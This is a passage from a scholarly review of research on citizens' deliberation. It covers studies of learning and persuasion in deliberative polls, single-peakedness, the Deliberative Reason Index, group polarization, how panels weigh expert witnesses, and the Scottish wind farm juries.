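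He may also not have ruled out the other explanations. He measured changes from April to August, and some had faded by August. He judged the quality of discussion by the participants' own opinions, because the project could afford to have experts code only seven of the 25 groups. And his tests are designed to detect knowledge that moves everyone in the same direction. Learning might instead harden views on both sides, changing many minds without changing the average.

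Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, partly closes that last gap. He measured how much each person's views changed, in either direction, during an online deliberative poll held in January 2004, during the American presidential primaries. People who learned more still did not change more. His quiz had 31 questions, many more than the quizzes in the other studies, but 24 of them asked where the candidates stood, which is of little use for judging the policies.

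Being the target of an argument did predict change. The 264 participants in his analysis met in 15 groups and talked by voice chat for a total of five hours. Software and human coders used the transcripts to record whom each speaker was addressing and whether the speaker gave reasons. Of 2,332 statements on the issues, 821 were directed at a particular person. Nearly 90% of these contained some justification, compared with 69% of statements to the whole group.

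Westwood then counted the reasoned remarks that each participant received from members more liberal and more conservative than they were. On the Iraq war, farm and industrial subsidies, free trade and protectionism, each remark from a more liberal member was associated with a liberal shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Remarks from more conservative members were associated with smaller conservative shifts, of 0.06 to 0.10 points, on all of these issues except protectionism.

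Westwood's study is probably the most detailed look at who said what to whom in a deliberative poll, but it is weaker evidence of persuasion than it first appears. Nobody assigned the arguments at random, and a participant who sounds undecided may attract more of them. A very conservative participant also has many people to his left, so he will tend to receive more "liberal" remarks, and he is likely to give a milder answer the second time whatever anyone says to him. Westwood allowed for how far each person started from the middle of the group, but not for which side they were on, so some of the apparent persuasion may have nothing to do with argument.

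He also had too few examples to compare strong justifications with poor ones, and treated them alike. He found that people changed their views when somebody gave them a reason, but not whether a better reason would have changed their views more, which is what matters for informed judgment.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because facts usually reach people inside arguments. If a neighbour persuades me that short prison sentences do more harm than good, I have learned something relevant, but I may still not know how many people are serving life. Researchers who measured learning with a quiz and persuasion by counting arguments would conclude that I had been persuaded without learning anything. Westwood himself suggests that knowledge may matter more on obscure questions than on the familiar partisan ones that his groups discussed. The New Haven results fit this idea fairly well.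 The Manchester results fit it less well, since knowledge predicted change there even though crime was not an obscure subject.

### Studying alone and talking to others

If the useful part of deliberation is the thinking, people might not need to meet. The philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that talk mainly prompts private reflection. He and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road in Queensland, Australia. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues report in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* that the jurors' attitudes changed most before they deliberated. They also point out that the study had no control group. It covers a single jury, so it is slight evidence on its own.

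The European poll offers some support, because participants also answered the questions on arrival. On the climate scale, they had already moved from 5.87 to 6.29 by then, and they reached 6.65 by the end of the event. More than half of the change therefore happened before the first session. Outside causes may explain some of it, since the control group also moved, but nobody questioned the control group in May.

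Minozzi and colleagues ran a randomised experiment between August and October 2017 to compare private study directly with discussion. They recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform, and assigned each to one of three conditions. Some discussed the issue online with other residents of their state, using a guide to the options and short videos. Others worked alone through a questionnaire in which they had to watch the same videos and face the same trade-offs. The rest could look at the material or skip it.

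People who worked alone did better than those who only had access to the material, and the overall effect of group discussion was almost twice that of working alone. The researchers found little sign that women, non-white people, less educated people or those who dislike conflict got less out of the discussion.

"Did better" refers to the researchers' average across dozens of survey questions, which covered factual knowledge but also satisfaction, emotions and whether people thought they had changed their minds. So the result does not mean that discussion doubles learning. It does count against the idea that a government could get the same benefits more cheaply by posting out a good workbook.

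The discussion may still be necessary even when opinions change a lot before it begins, because people who expect to defend their opinions in front of strangers have a reason to read the briefing carefully. If organisers cancelled the meeting, participants might prepare much less.

### How long the changes last

In the European poll, most of the changes were still there two months later, though some had shrunk. The climate average fell from 6.65 at the end of the event to 6.32 in August, while the average on immigration continued to rise slightly. In Manchester, participants had not become better informed about politics in general by the end of the weekend, but they had by a third interview about ten months later.

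The longest follow-up of opinions comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. They discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, and a control group of 844 answered the same surveys. Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes on 26 proposals. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' averages had moved closer together on 20 of them, while the control group hardly changed. In a few cases the averages converged because one party had shifted by as much as 40 percentage points.

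Ten months later, in July 2020, much of this change had faded. The researchers combined each person's answers to the 26 questions into a single left-right score. Participants' scores had moved most of the way back, and no clear effect remained compared with the control group.

The organisers reply that a government consults a mini-public to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds, so it doesn't matter if they forget them later. This is a fair defence of the advice, since nobody overturns a court's verdict because the jurors have forgotten the evidence. But people often keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. If participants had worked out which policies suited their own values, one might expect more of their conclusions to last. Perhaps a bitter election campaign gave them new reasons to change their minds, or perhaps some of the agreement in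 Dallas depended on being with the other participants. The follow-up surveys cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Shortly before the November 2020 election, participants intended to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The organisers attribute this difference to a "civic awakening", in which the weekend made people pay more attention to politics and connect their vote with their policy views. The result is surprising because the same people's policy views had largely returned to where they started, and closer attention to politics does not in itself favour either candidate. Other researchers would need to find a similar effect after another event before anyone relied on it.

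## Do views become better reasoned, or only more alike?

If a group's answers shift over a weekend, its members may have thought the question through, or they may have drifted towards what others in the group seemed to want. The change in the average survey answer doesn't show which happened. Some researchers have therefore looked for a pattern that good reasoning should produce in a group's answers even when members still disagree. Others have looked for signs of group pressure, such as views becoming more alike, becoming more extreme, or moving towards those of richer and better-educated members.

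### Agreeing on what the quarrel is about

Suppose three people have to choose between coal, natural gas and wind power. From best to worst, the first ranks them coal, gas, wind; the second gas, wind, coal; and the third wind, coal, gas. If they vote on two options at a time, coal beats gas, gas beats wind and wind beats coal, each by two votes to one. Every option loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

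Coal, gas and wind lie in that order on a line from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. A set of rankings is single-peaked if everyone likes the options less the further they lie from that person's favourite. The first two people fit this line. The third does not, because she prefers coal, at the far end, to gas, which is next to her favourite. No other order would fit all three people, only two at most, because a ranking of three options fits unless it puts the middle one last, and each option here is somebody's last choice.

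If the third person changes her ranking to C > B > A, all three rankings fit the line A-B-C, and gas beats both coal and wind by two votes to one. The three people still have different favourites, so they agree no more than before about what to build, but they now seem to agree that the choice is between low cost and clean air. Her earlier ranking need not have been confused, though, since someone might want wind first and the cheapest power second because she thinks gas is a poor compromise.

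In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) studied nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the monarchy in Britain and Australia, and the two New Haven questions. Before and after each poll, they measured the largest share of participants whose preferences fit a single line, with each person liking options less the further they lay from their favourite in either direction. The share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but did not rise on the three familiar ones. Agreement on a first choice increased on only four of the 13 issues.

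This may be weaker evidence than it looks that people came to see the choices in a common way without being pushed into the same conclusion. A person without a single favourite cannot fit any line, and many participants had none beforehand. The last two columns of the table leave those people out, using the counts that List and colleagues published.

| Issue | Everyone: fit one line before | Everyone: after | With a single favourite: before | With a single favourite: after |
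|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing, New Haven | 52% | 80% | 57% | 82% |
| Electricity supply, Texas (the company CPL) | 39% | 52% | 58% | 54% |
| Airport, New Haven | 77% | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| Head of state, Australia | 83% | 78% | 86% | 81% |

In New Haven, the improvement on tax sharing holds on either count. The whole rise in the CPL poll comes from more participants having a single favourite, 206 of the 216 at the end compared with 146 at the start. Across all 13 issues, the same recalculation cuts the average gain from 10 points to about 5. Helping people make up their minds is a worthwhile result of deliberation, but a different one from bringing them to share a view of the problem.

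The best-fitting line may not mean anything to the participants either. For another Texas company, it ran from fossil fuels to wind and solar power, then conservation, then buying electricity from elsewhere, an order that is hard to recognise as a scale anyone has in mind.

People's rankings can also fit a line without much thought, if they copy the ranking of a party or politician they trust. List and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the gain averaged 15 points among participants who scored well on the final knowledge quiz and 5 points among the others. As in Manchester, though, prior knowledge may explain part of the difference, since well-informed people may organise their opinions better anyway.

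### Do conclusions match the reasons?

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) developed a more direct test, the Deliberative Reason Index, in *How Deliberation Happens*. Before and after the event, participants place 20 to 40 statements about the issue on a scale from "most agree" to "most disagree" and rank a handful of policy options. Jurors considering the Bloomfield Track, a road in Queensland, judged whether erosion from it was permanently damaging coral reefs and whether everyone in the state was better off for having the road. They then ranked five options, from closing it to covering it with bitumen.

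The researchers take every possible pair of participants and calculate two correlations: *c* for how similarly the two people judged the statements, and *p* for how similarly they ranked the options. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite order. Two people who see the issue in much the same way should want much the same policy, and people who see it differently should want different ones. In either case *c* and *p* should be close together. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the index as

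DRI = 1 − (2 / N) × Σ |c − p|

where N is the number of pairs and the sum runs over all of them. The score is therefore 1 minus twice the average gap.

With two people there is only one pair. Say that Ann and Bob largely agree on the statements (*c* = 0.7), but their rankings of the options are unrelated (*p* = 0). The gap is 0.7 and the score is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. If they discuss the road and *p* rises to 0.6, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the score rises to 0.8. Now take two people who disagree about both, with *c* and *p* at −0.5. They have no gap and get a perfect score of 1, although they would vote against each other. (Flechtner gives the range as −1 to 1, but a pair with *c* = 1 and *p* = −1 would score −3. No group in the 2024 study scored below −0.07.)

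Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, 17 of them made up of lay citizens and two of stakeholders. Scores rose in 16, and taking part raised a person's score by about 0.11 on average. The table shows some of the results.

| Group | People who answered both surveys | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield Track jury | 12 | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala, Sweden: members worked out their own discussion rules and had mindfulness training | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
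| Uppsala: organisers explained the rules | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala: control group | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian jury on genome editing | 17 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Control group for the genome editing jury | 19 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 52 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Neither of the two control groups improved much, which counts against the idea that people simply get better at taking the survey. But the control groups had only 39 people between them. Only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated gave usable answers, and people who fill in a long survey twice may be more conscientious than the rest.

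The best predictor of improvement was "group building", the effort at the start to get members used to each other and to the rules of discussion. The researchers graded it from 1 (hardly any introductions) to 5 (members write their own rules and receive mental training). From grade 1 to grade 5, the average change in score was −0.13, 0.04, 0.13, 0.20 and 0.24, though the first and last figures each come from a single forum. In the fairest comparison, two groups in Uppsala discussed the same subject, and the group with more elaborate preparation gained only 0.05 more. Age, sex, education and the number of days made no clear difference.

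Group building seemed to matter most on complex issues, meaning those with a broad remit, a lot of science or a wide geographical reach. On these issues, groups also tended to score worse when their advice would directly affect a decision. Niemeyer and colleagues suspect that members then start bargaining for their preferred policy. This would be awkward for governments, which mostly convene panels on complex questions because they intend to use the answer. But the finding comes from a statistical model with six forum-level effects and only 16 forums, so it should be tested before it is used as a reason to limit panels' influence on decisions.

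A discussion can be polite without scoring high on the index. Flechtner applied the index to groups of five AI language models, which discussed 12 topics from citizens' assemblies in 1,980 trials. The groups matched human groups in giving reasons and showing respect, but their scores rose only slightly.

### How a group can score well and be wrong

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity cannot explain the gains. If members only copied each other's conclusions, they would agree more on the options but no more on the statements, and the gap between the two levels of agreement would widen. This holds only if members agreed on the options at least as much as on the statements to begin with. In many of the forums, members started out agreeing more on the statements, as Ann and Bob do. If Bob copies Ann's ranking, *p* goes from 0 to 1, the gap falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and their score rises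 from −0.4 to 0.4 without any reasoning on his part. The Bloomfield jurors, who improved more than any other group, had also largely agreed on the statements beforehand and then converged on the options.

The researchers have two better replies. Participants answered in private, so they had little to gain by pretending to agree. In Uppsala, pairs who still disagreed about both statements and options also became more consistent, which copying would not produce.

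Scores can also rise because people leave. In a forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics walked out once they realised they would not prevail, and the remaining group became more coherent.

The index can also give high scores to people who answer at random. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated such people and obtained average scores of 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. This happens because random answers tend to put both of a pair's correlations near zero, and therefore close to each other. The 2024 study calculated the correlations differently, so Veri's figures do not apply to it directly, but it has the same problem. By the formula above, pairs who answered at random about 30 statements and five options would score about 0.1 on average, and with ten options about 0.4. A score of 0.4 therefore means little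 by itself, and only a change on the same survey is informative. Veri proposes giving less weight to pairs with weak correlations. When he did so for five Swiss panels, their gains hardly changed.

The result also depends on which statements and options the survey's writers include. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) stresses that both lists must be complete. If the statements omit a consideration that matters to some members, those members will look inconsistent when they are not. The same can happen to people who accept the same statements but weigh them differently. Two jurors may agree that the road harms the reef and that it helps remote communities, and still rank the options differently because one cares more about the reef.

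Above all, neither single-peakedness nor the index measures whether people's shared understanding of an issue is correct. Three people who all believed that coal was the cleanest fuel could have perfectly single-peaked preferences. The Danish panel on gene therapy could have had a perfect score on the index while every member relied on the experts' incomplete answer about patents. Coherence is evidence that people's conclusions follow from their own values, which is the second of the four tests, but not that they understand the options.

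### When like-minded people deliberate

Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after a discussion than before it. The term refers to a shift in the group's average view. Members of a polarizing group may end up closer to each other because they have all moved the same way.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, asked 63 Colorado citizens to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinion within the groups also became more uniform.

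*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that even people's anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so participants were not just keeping quiet in front of the others. They may have been persuaded, but by one-sided arguments, since six liberals can give each other many reasons for a climate treaty and few against it. Each might reason quite well from what they heard and still end up with a worse-informed view than they could have formed by talking with people who disagreed.

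The experiment shows what can happen when organisers sort people into groups by opinion, which mini-publics normally avoid. Sunstein (2000) had already acknowledged that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to their distinctive setting, in which participants receive material on each issue.

Deliberating with like-minded people may not always make views more extreme. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä examined like-minded groups in Finland in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015). In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues count the Finnish results as broadly similar to those from deliberative polls, where strong polarization is not the rule. If so, the way organisers run the discussion probably also affects whether groups polarize.

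### What happened in 372 mixed groups

Luskin and colleagues carried out by far the largest test of group pressure. They examined 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. As most groups discussed several issues, this gave them 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and asked three questions about each combination:

- Did the members' opinions become less spread out (homogenization)?
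- Did the group's average move towards the nearer end of the scale (polarization)?
- Did it move towards the initial average of the men, the better educated or the better off (domination)?

If people's changes of mind were unrelated to these patterns, each pattern would occur about half the time. Homogenization occurred in 60% of cases, but it was slight. Polarization occurred in 45%, so groups moved towards the middle somewhat more often than towards an extreme. The average movement was 0.022, less than if five people in a group of 20 had each moved a tenth of the scale. Domination occurred in 45% to 49% of cases, depending on whether the researchers looked at sex, education, income or all three together. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further when the researchers looked at each trait separately.

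Participants' views changed a good deal despite these small numbers. The average person's answer moved by 0.2, a fifth of the scale, but the changes were not in the directions that group pressure would predict.

Luskin and colleagues go too far in concluding that participants were mostly weighing the merits. Averages near zero rule out a general tendency, but they are compatible with strong pressure in some groups and the opposite in others. The method would also miss a confident plumber who persuades a table of graduates, because it measures domination by social category, not by personality. The team includes Fishkin, who invented the format, although others could repeat the calculation.

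Large shifts in one direction are particularly hard to interpret. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one of Fishkin's deliberations, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Fishkin credits what participants learned about these immigrants' taxes and crime rates, but the shift would also bring Republicans closer to the Democrats at their tables.

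### Who speaks, and who is heard

Average opinions don't show much about who did the talking. According to Luskin and colleagues, Alice Siu measured word counts and speaking time in deliberative polls and found that advantaged and disadvantaged members spoke about equally. In another forum, David Dutwin found that men and women spoke about equally and raised about as many topics, as did members of different racial groups. Niemeyer and colleagues, who summarise Dutwin's work, also cite a less encouraging study of the 2009 European poll, in which Marlène Gerber and others judged the least educated participants, particularly those from Europe's periphery, to be the least skilled at deliberating. The more skilled speakers did listen to them respectfully and seemed just as open-minded.

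Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg showed in experiments that the proportion of women in a group affects the discussion, and that the effect depends on the group's decision rule. So having equal numbers of men and women in the room is not enough if organisers seat one woman with five men.

Some critics think better seating cannot solve the problem. *Deliberative democracy*, an overview on a Tufts University site, lists an objection from the philosopher Nancy Fraser. She argues that drawing marginalised people into one discussion with powerful people generally suppresses their voice, so they do better when they can first talk among themselves. This is in tension with the lesson from Colorado, where talking among themselves drove people to extremes. A panel could hold separate meetings first and seat people at mixed tables afterwards, but the polls described here did not test that arrangement.

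Equal speaking time does not guarantee equal influence. A member may speak for her full share and change nobody's mind, or say one sentence that everyone remembers. Even if members had equal influence, the group could still reason badly.

### What the better groups have in common

Luskin and colleagues name three features that they think protect deliberative polls:

- Nobody asks the participants for a joint decision. People who must reach consensus will become more alike by design, as the Danish panels probably did.
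- Moderators discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion. Members may say that a policy would raise prices, but not yet announce that they are for or against it, which leaves them freer to change their minds.
- Organisers draw a random sample and then assign people to tables at random, so that most groups contain a range of opinions and backgrounds.

Balanced briefings and questions to competing experts presumably help as well, because they supply arguments that a table might not think of by itself.

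These explanations are plausible, but few studies have varied one feature at a time. The Colorado groups differed from a deliberative poll in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The evidence is probably best for mixing people of different opinions, since the defining feature of the Colorado groups was that their members were like-minded. The case against joint decisions is weaker, because citizens' juries normally have to agree on recommendations, and several in the 2024 study still became considerably more coherent.

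An assembly that has to produce a joint answer can still adopt most of this. It can randomly reassign members to tables and put off any show of hands until the end. It can also have each member fill in a private questionnaire before the final vote, so that readers of its report can see how much members agreed before they had to settle on a joint answer.

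## Do panels judge for themselves, or follow their witnesses and organisers?

Mixed tables and private questionnaires protect panel members from pressure by other members, but not from a misleading witness or a slanted question, because everyone in the room hears the same witness and answers the same question. Philosophers have worked out fairly precisely what lay people can do when experts disagree. There is much less evidence on what real panels do, and the most detailed comes from three juries that considered wind farms in Scotland.

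### Choosing between experts

Suppose that two experts contradict each other and a lay person cannot assess either one's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Some philosophers hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to, but that principle is useless here, since it supports both experts equally and they cannot both be right. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that the novice might use instead:

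- the arguments that the two experts give;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal qualifications;
- their interests and biases;
- how often they have been right before.

Most premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check them. She can still watch the experts debate, and if one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But a quick, smooth reply may only show that the witness has had practice, and Goldman calls judging experts by their performance "a very delicate matter". The Danish panel of 2003 repeated one persuasive witness almost word for word, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether that witness was persuasive because of knowledge or practice.

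Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to pay for studies of their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but it still helps a novice to know who paid. She will find it much harder to notice a bias that a whole field shares.

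Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001 few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. Qualifications are also better evidence if the people who award them have good track records.

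Goldman admits that jurors can't investigate their witnesses' track records. Panels have a further difficulty, because they often consider technologies too new for anyone to have a track record. And even if an engineer has always predicted accident rates correctly, that doesn't show she knows how many accidents a country should accept.

### When several witnesses agree

It seems obvious that two experts who agree deserve more trust than one. Goldman shows that this depends on how the second one reached her opinion. Let X and Y stand for two experts' each believing some claim H. How far their agreement should move the novice depends on this ratio:

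[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first fraction compares how likely X is to believe the claim if it is true and if it is false. The second makes the same comparison for Y, given that X believes the claim.

If X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the first fraction is 4, and a novice who started at 50% should move to 80%. If Y is equally reliable and judged independently, the second fraction is also 4, the product is 16, and the novice should move to 94%. If Y believes whatever X believes, the second fraction is 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as she does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong.

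Y's agreement therefore counts only if she might have caught X's mistake, for instance by running her own experiment or testing X's reasons against objections. So a small group of independent experts can count for more than a larger group that follows a leader.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The proof is open to doubt because people usually choose whom to follow. If ten competent doctors defer to one specialist, they may add no evidence about the patient, but their choice is evidence that the specialist is good. Goldman's calculation is most convincing when the novice already knows how reliable the expert being followed is, which a panel member seldom does.

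A panel that hears five witnesses will also struggle to tell who learned what from whom. The Danish witnesses who agreed that nobody could patent a medical treatment may all have had the same national practice in mind. If so, hearing the claim from several of them should have made the panel hardly more confident than hearing it from one.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that citizens don't need to understand the science if they can reliably judge which scientists are trustworthy and what those scientists agree on. Signs of untrustworthiness include picking out convenient statistics and misrepresenting an opponent's work. She applies her criteria to global warming and finds that anyone with an ordinary education and internet access could use them easily. She also notes that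 surveys show a gap between public opinion and the scientific consensus, so people evidently don't always make these checks or don't accept the result.

Critics doubt that the checks are so easy. Panellists cannot tell that a witness has picked convenient statistics unless they know which ones she left out, and that takes some expertise. Anderson's approach probably works best where a large scientific community has studied a question for decades and its main bodies have published their conclusions. A panel could then ask one witness to report what the field agrees on. Organisers who instead invite one witness for each side may conceal a consensus, because the two sides then look equal even if scientists are divided a hundred to one.

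### Aims for citizens, means for experts

If checking experts is this difficult, one could ask lay people to do less of it. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens deliberate about the aims of policy while experts work out the means and their consequences. His reasons, as the blog post *values only voting* (2017) summarises them, are that the typical citizen is competent to choose the aims of government but would have to become an expert in sociology, economics and political science to know the best means.

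This idea is attractive for technical questions, and it resembles what many organisers say they want from a panel. The main objection is that people have good reasons to care about means too. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, endorse this objection, which they take from the political theorist John Parkinson, and add that Christiano's scheme gives experts a great deal of power without citizens' consent. For example, a country that wants to halve its emissions from electricity could build wind farms or make electricity more expensive. Both might meet the target, but much of the burden would fall on villagers near the turbines in the first case and on poor households in the second. An expert who chooses between them is making a value judgment, in addition to those she made in deciding how much evidence was enough.

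Christiano could reply that citizens should state these concerns as further aims, such as "do not make poor households pay". This works if citizens can think of the concerns in advance. But people often discover what they care about only when they see a concrete plan, so a panel that sets aims should probably see some detailed options before it finishes.

Even when citizens decide only on values, somebody has to present the aims they choose from. Whoever does so influences the choice, because the way options are arranged affects what people pick. Ivanković, in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, asks whether the scheme can cope with this effect.

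### Three juries on wind farms

Between November 2013 and February 2014, researchers held citizens' juries in three Scottish towns. Aberfeldy had large wind farms nearby, Helensburgh had a proposal for one, and Coldstream had neither. A polling firm recruited the 47 jurors on the street and at their doors without telling them the subject, which should have kept people from joining because they already cared about wind farms.

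Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, to say which principles should guide decisions about wind farms in Scotland, and why. On the first Saturday it heard five witnesses. One, who was supposed to be neutral, introduced energy and climate change. Two then argued for wind power or wind farms and two against, in opposing pairs. They spoke for 10 to 15 minutes each and took questions for about 20 minutes per session. Witnesses answered the remaining questions in writing, and none of them attended the second Saturday, when the jurors deliberated.

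Jurors found the neutral witness helpful but doubted that he was neutral. Some of the other witnesses doubted it too, and one complained that nobody was there to cross-examine him. The jurors did question him, but he was the only witness who spoke without an opponent, so they had less help in finding weak points. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review is a panel that studies a ballot measure and writes a summary for voters. Campaigners there also questioned whether its neutral witnesses were neutral, and the organisers found such people particularly hard to recruit. Roberts and colleagues suggest this is partly because witnesses are unpaid and people with strong views are more motivated to turn up.

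All the witnesses who spoke in favour of wind worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. They felt answerable to their investors and members, and their opponents called them an "industry mouthpiece". Witnesses who worked outside universities considered academics "loose cannons" who could say what they liked. Every witness thought only their own evidence was sound.

Roberts and colleagues report that witnesses' presence and storytelling affected whether jurors believed their evidence, which is what Goldman would worry about. They also report that jurors' questions and discussions dealt mostly with facts and clarification and much less with emotional reactions, and regard this as good evidence that jurors were not swayed by how witnesses performed. That conclusion is a little generous, because a juror can ask sensible factual questions and still believe the answers of the witness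 she likes best. Testing it would require asking each juror how far she trusted each witness, then checking whether her views moved towards the one she trusted most, which the study did not do. Its lead author also co-wrote the project's own report, so the assessment is not independent.

The juries were almost a natural experiment. The organisers wanted the same witnesses in all three towns, but for two of the roles, one on each side, one town had a different speaker from the other two. If jurors follow charismatic witnesses, their views should have diverged between towns where the speakers differed. But the towns also differed in how much experience they had of wind farms, so nobody could separate the two effects. A better test would randomly assign similar groups to different witnesses, adapting the New Haven design, in which researchers randomly chose what people discussed first.

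Four of the seven witnesses doubted how much the jurors could learn, and one thought they took in nothing. These opinions deserve little weight, because most of the witnesses left after their own session and none saw the jurors deliberate.

### What the jurors did with the evidence

Each jury split into two groups on the second Saturday to draft its principles. The transcripts of these six discussions show that jurors treated some kinds of evidence differently from others.

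The jurors were confident with economics. One in Helensburgh wanted to know what a wind farm really cost, how much the developer had paid for the land and where the money came from. Another suggested an itemised bill, so that local people could compare the expense with their savings on electricity. The group was asked for principles but soon began designing a way to apply them, which supports Parkinson's point that people do not stop at aims. Jurors were also alert to uncertainty about technology. In Coldstream, they pointed out that evidence on today's turbines might be a poor guide to an investment lasting 25 years.

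The jurors mostly asked for clear, unbiased facts on health and the environment. The researchers who analysed the transcripts think jurors deferred too much on these topics, hoping that an authoritative answer would spare them the work of weighing the evidence. This criticism has some merit, because the jurors rarely discussed what would make evidence unbiased, though some wanted to know who had paid for it.

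But asking for better facts is often reasonable. When a group in Aberfeldy tried to decide whether wind farms harm the health of people living nearby, members borrowed "not proven", a verdict then available to Scottish criminal courts. People who have heard conflicting medical claims they cannot settle do well to suspend judgment rather than believe the more confident speaker.

Jurors did not simply repeat what witnesses had told them, either. When one person in Aberfeldy took up an anti-wind witness's framing, the rest of the group criticised and rejected it. A few jurors there opposed wind farms before the event and still did at the end, and some in Coldstream continued to question the evidence for climate change. Independence from witnesses is not valuable in itself, though, because a juror who ignores all the testimony is independent but learns nothing.

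### Who chooses the witnesses

Since the jurors in these cases knew little beyond what they heard and read, it matters a good deal who invited the speakers. The blog post *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) quotes the political scientist O'Malley, who, speaking from his own experience, called the choice of experts "highly significant". Roberts and colleagues consider it worst for the commissioning body to recommend witnesses, better for an oversight board to do so, and best for the participants to name the people they want to hear. They compared the wind farm juries with nine other projects on energy and the environment, some of which appear below.

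| Process | Citizens | Witnesses | Who chose the witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change summit, England, 2007 | 152 | 5 | The organisers |
| Wind farms, Scotland, 2013–14 | 47 in three juries | 5 per jury | An oversight board |
| Fracking, Lancashire, 2016 | 15 | 5 | An oversight board |
| Infrastructure, Victoria, 2016 | 43 in each of two juries | 17 and 8 | An oversight board for the first day, then the jurors |
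| Nuclear industry, South Australia, first jury, 2016 | 50 | 23 | The jurors, from 85 people who had written to a public inquiry |
| Nuclear industry, South Australia, second jury, 2016 | 350 | 31 | The jurors, from 200 names, 40 of which they had added themselves |

Participants who choose their own witnesses may not know enough at the start to say whom they need to hear, and they may pick people who agree with them. The South Australian method deals with the first problem fairly well, because jurors worked from a long list and could add to it. It does less about the second, since a jury that leans one way could still fill most of the places with sympathetic speakers, though somebody in a diverse group will probably object.

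It also takes time, and longer processes tended to hear more witnesses. The Scottish organisers had only two days per jury and struggled to fill even seven places. They approached 25 people, and one of the seven who accepted was a member of the oversight board, because they could find nobody else. None of the seven was a woman, although the organisers had invited several. Women were under-represented in nearly all of the comparison projects, and three had no female witnesses. Roberts, Salamon and colleagues argue in *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion* that assemblies should publish who their experts were. Outsiders could then see which kinds of people a panel did not hear, though a varied list of speakers can still leave out an important argument.

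### Who writes the question

Jurors can more easily challenge a witness's doubtful claim than consider an option nobody has mentioned. In 1999 a citizens' jury of 14 people advised Edinburgh's council on reducing air pollution. On the first day, witnesses presented evidence on the five measures in the council's own strategy. The jurors were free to criticise these measures, but any other measure would have had to come from a juror or from a witness who volunteered it.

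The environment ministry meant to use the English climate summit of 2007 in preparing a climate bill. The government's speaker had 20 minutes, speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia had five minutes each, and no speaker presented an opposing argument. Leaving out someone who denied that the climate was warming would be reasonable, for the reasons Anderson gives, but informed people disagreed about whether the government's policy was the right response and who should pay for it. If participants approved of the policy after a day and a half of this, the minister would have learned little about what they might have thought after hearing its critics.

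The Scottish question also framed the issue, by asking about wind farms and not energy in general. But at the end of the first Saturday the jurors set their own agenda for the second, and both Helensburgh and Aberfeldy included alternatives to wind power. Aberfeldy, the town that already had wind farms, also added local control. This suggests that people can widen a narrow question when they set the agenda, at least if the missing subject is obvious. The Danish panel of 2003 had a harder task because the slant was in its briefing, and an assumption in background material is easier to overlook than a missing energy source.

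### Safeguards

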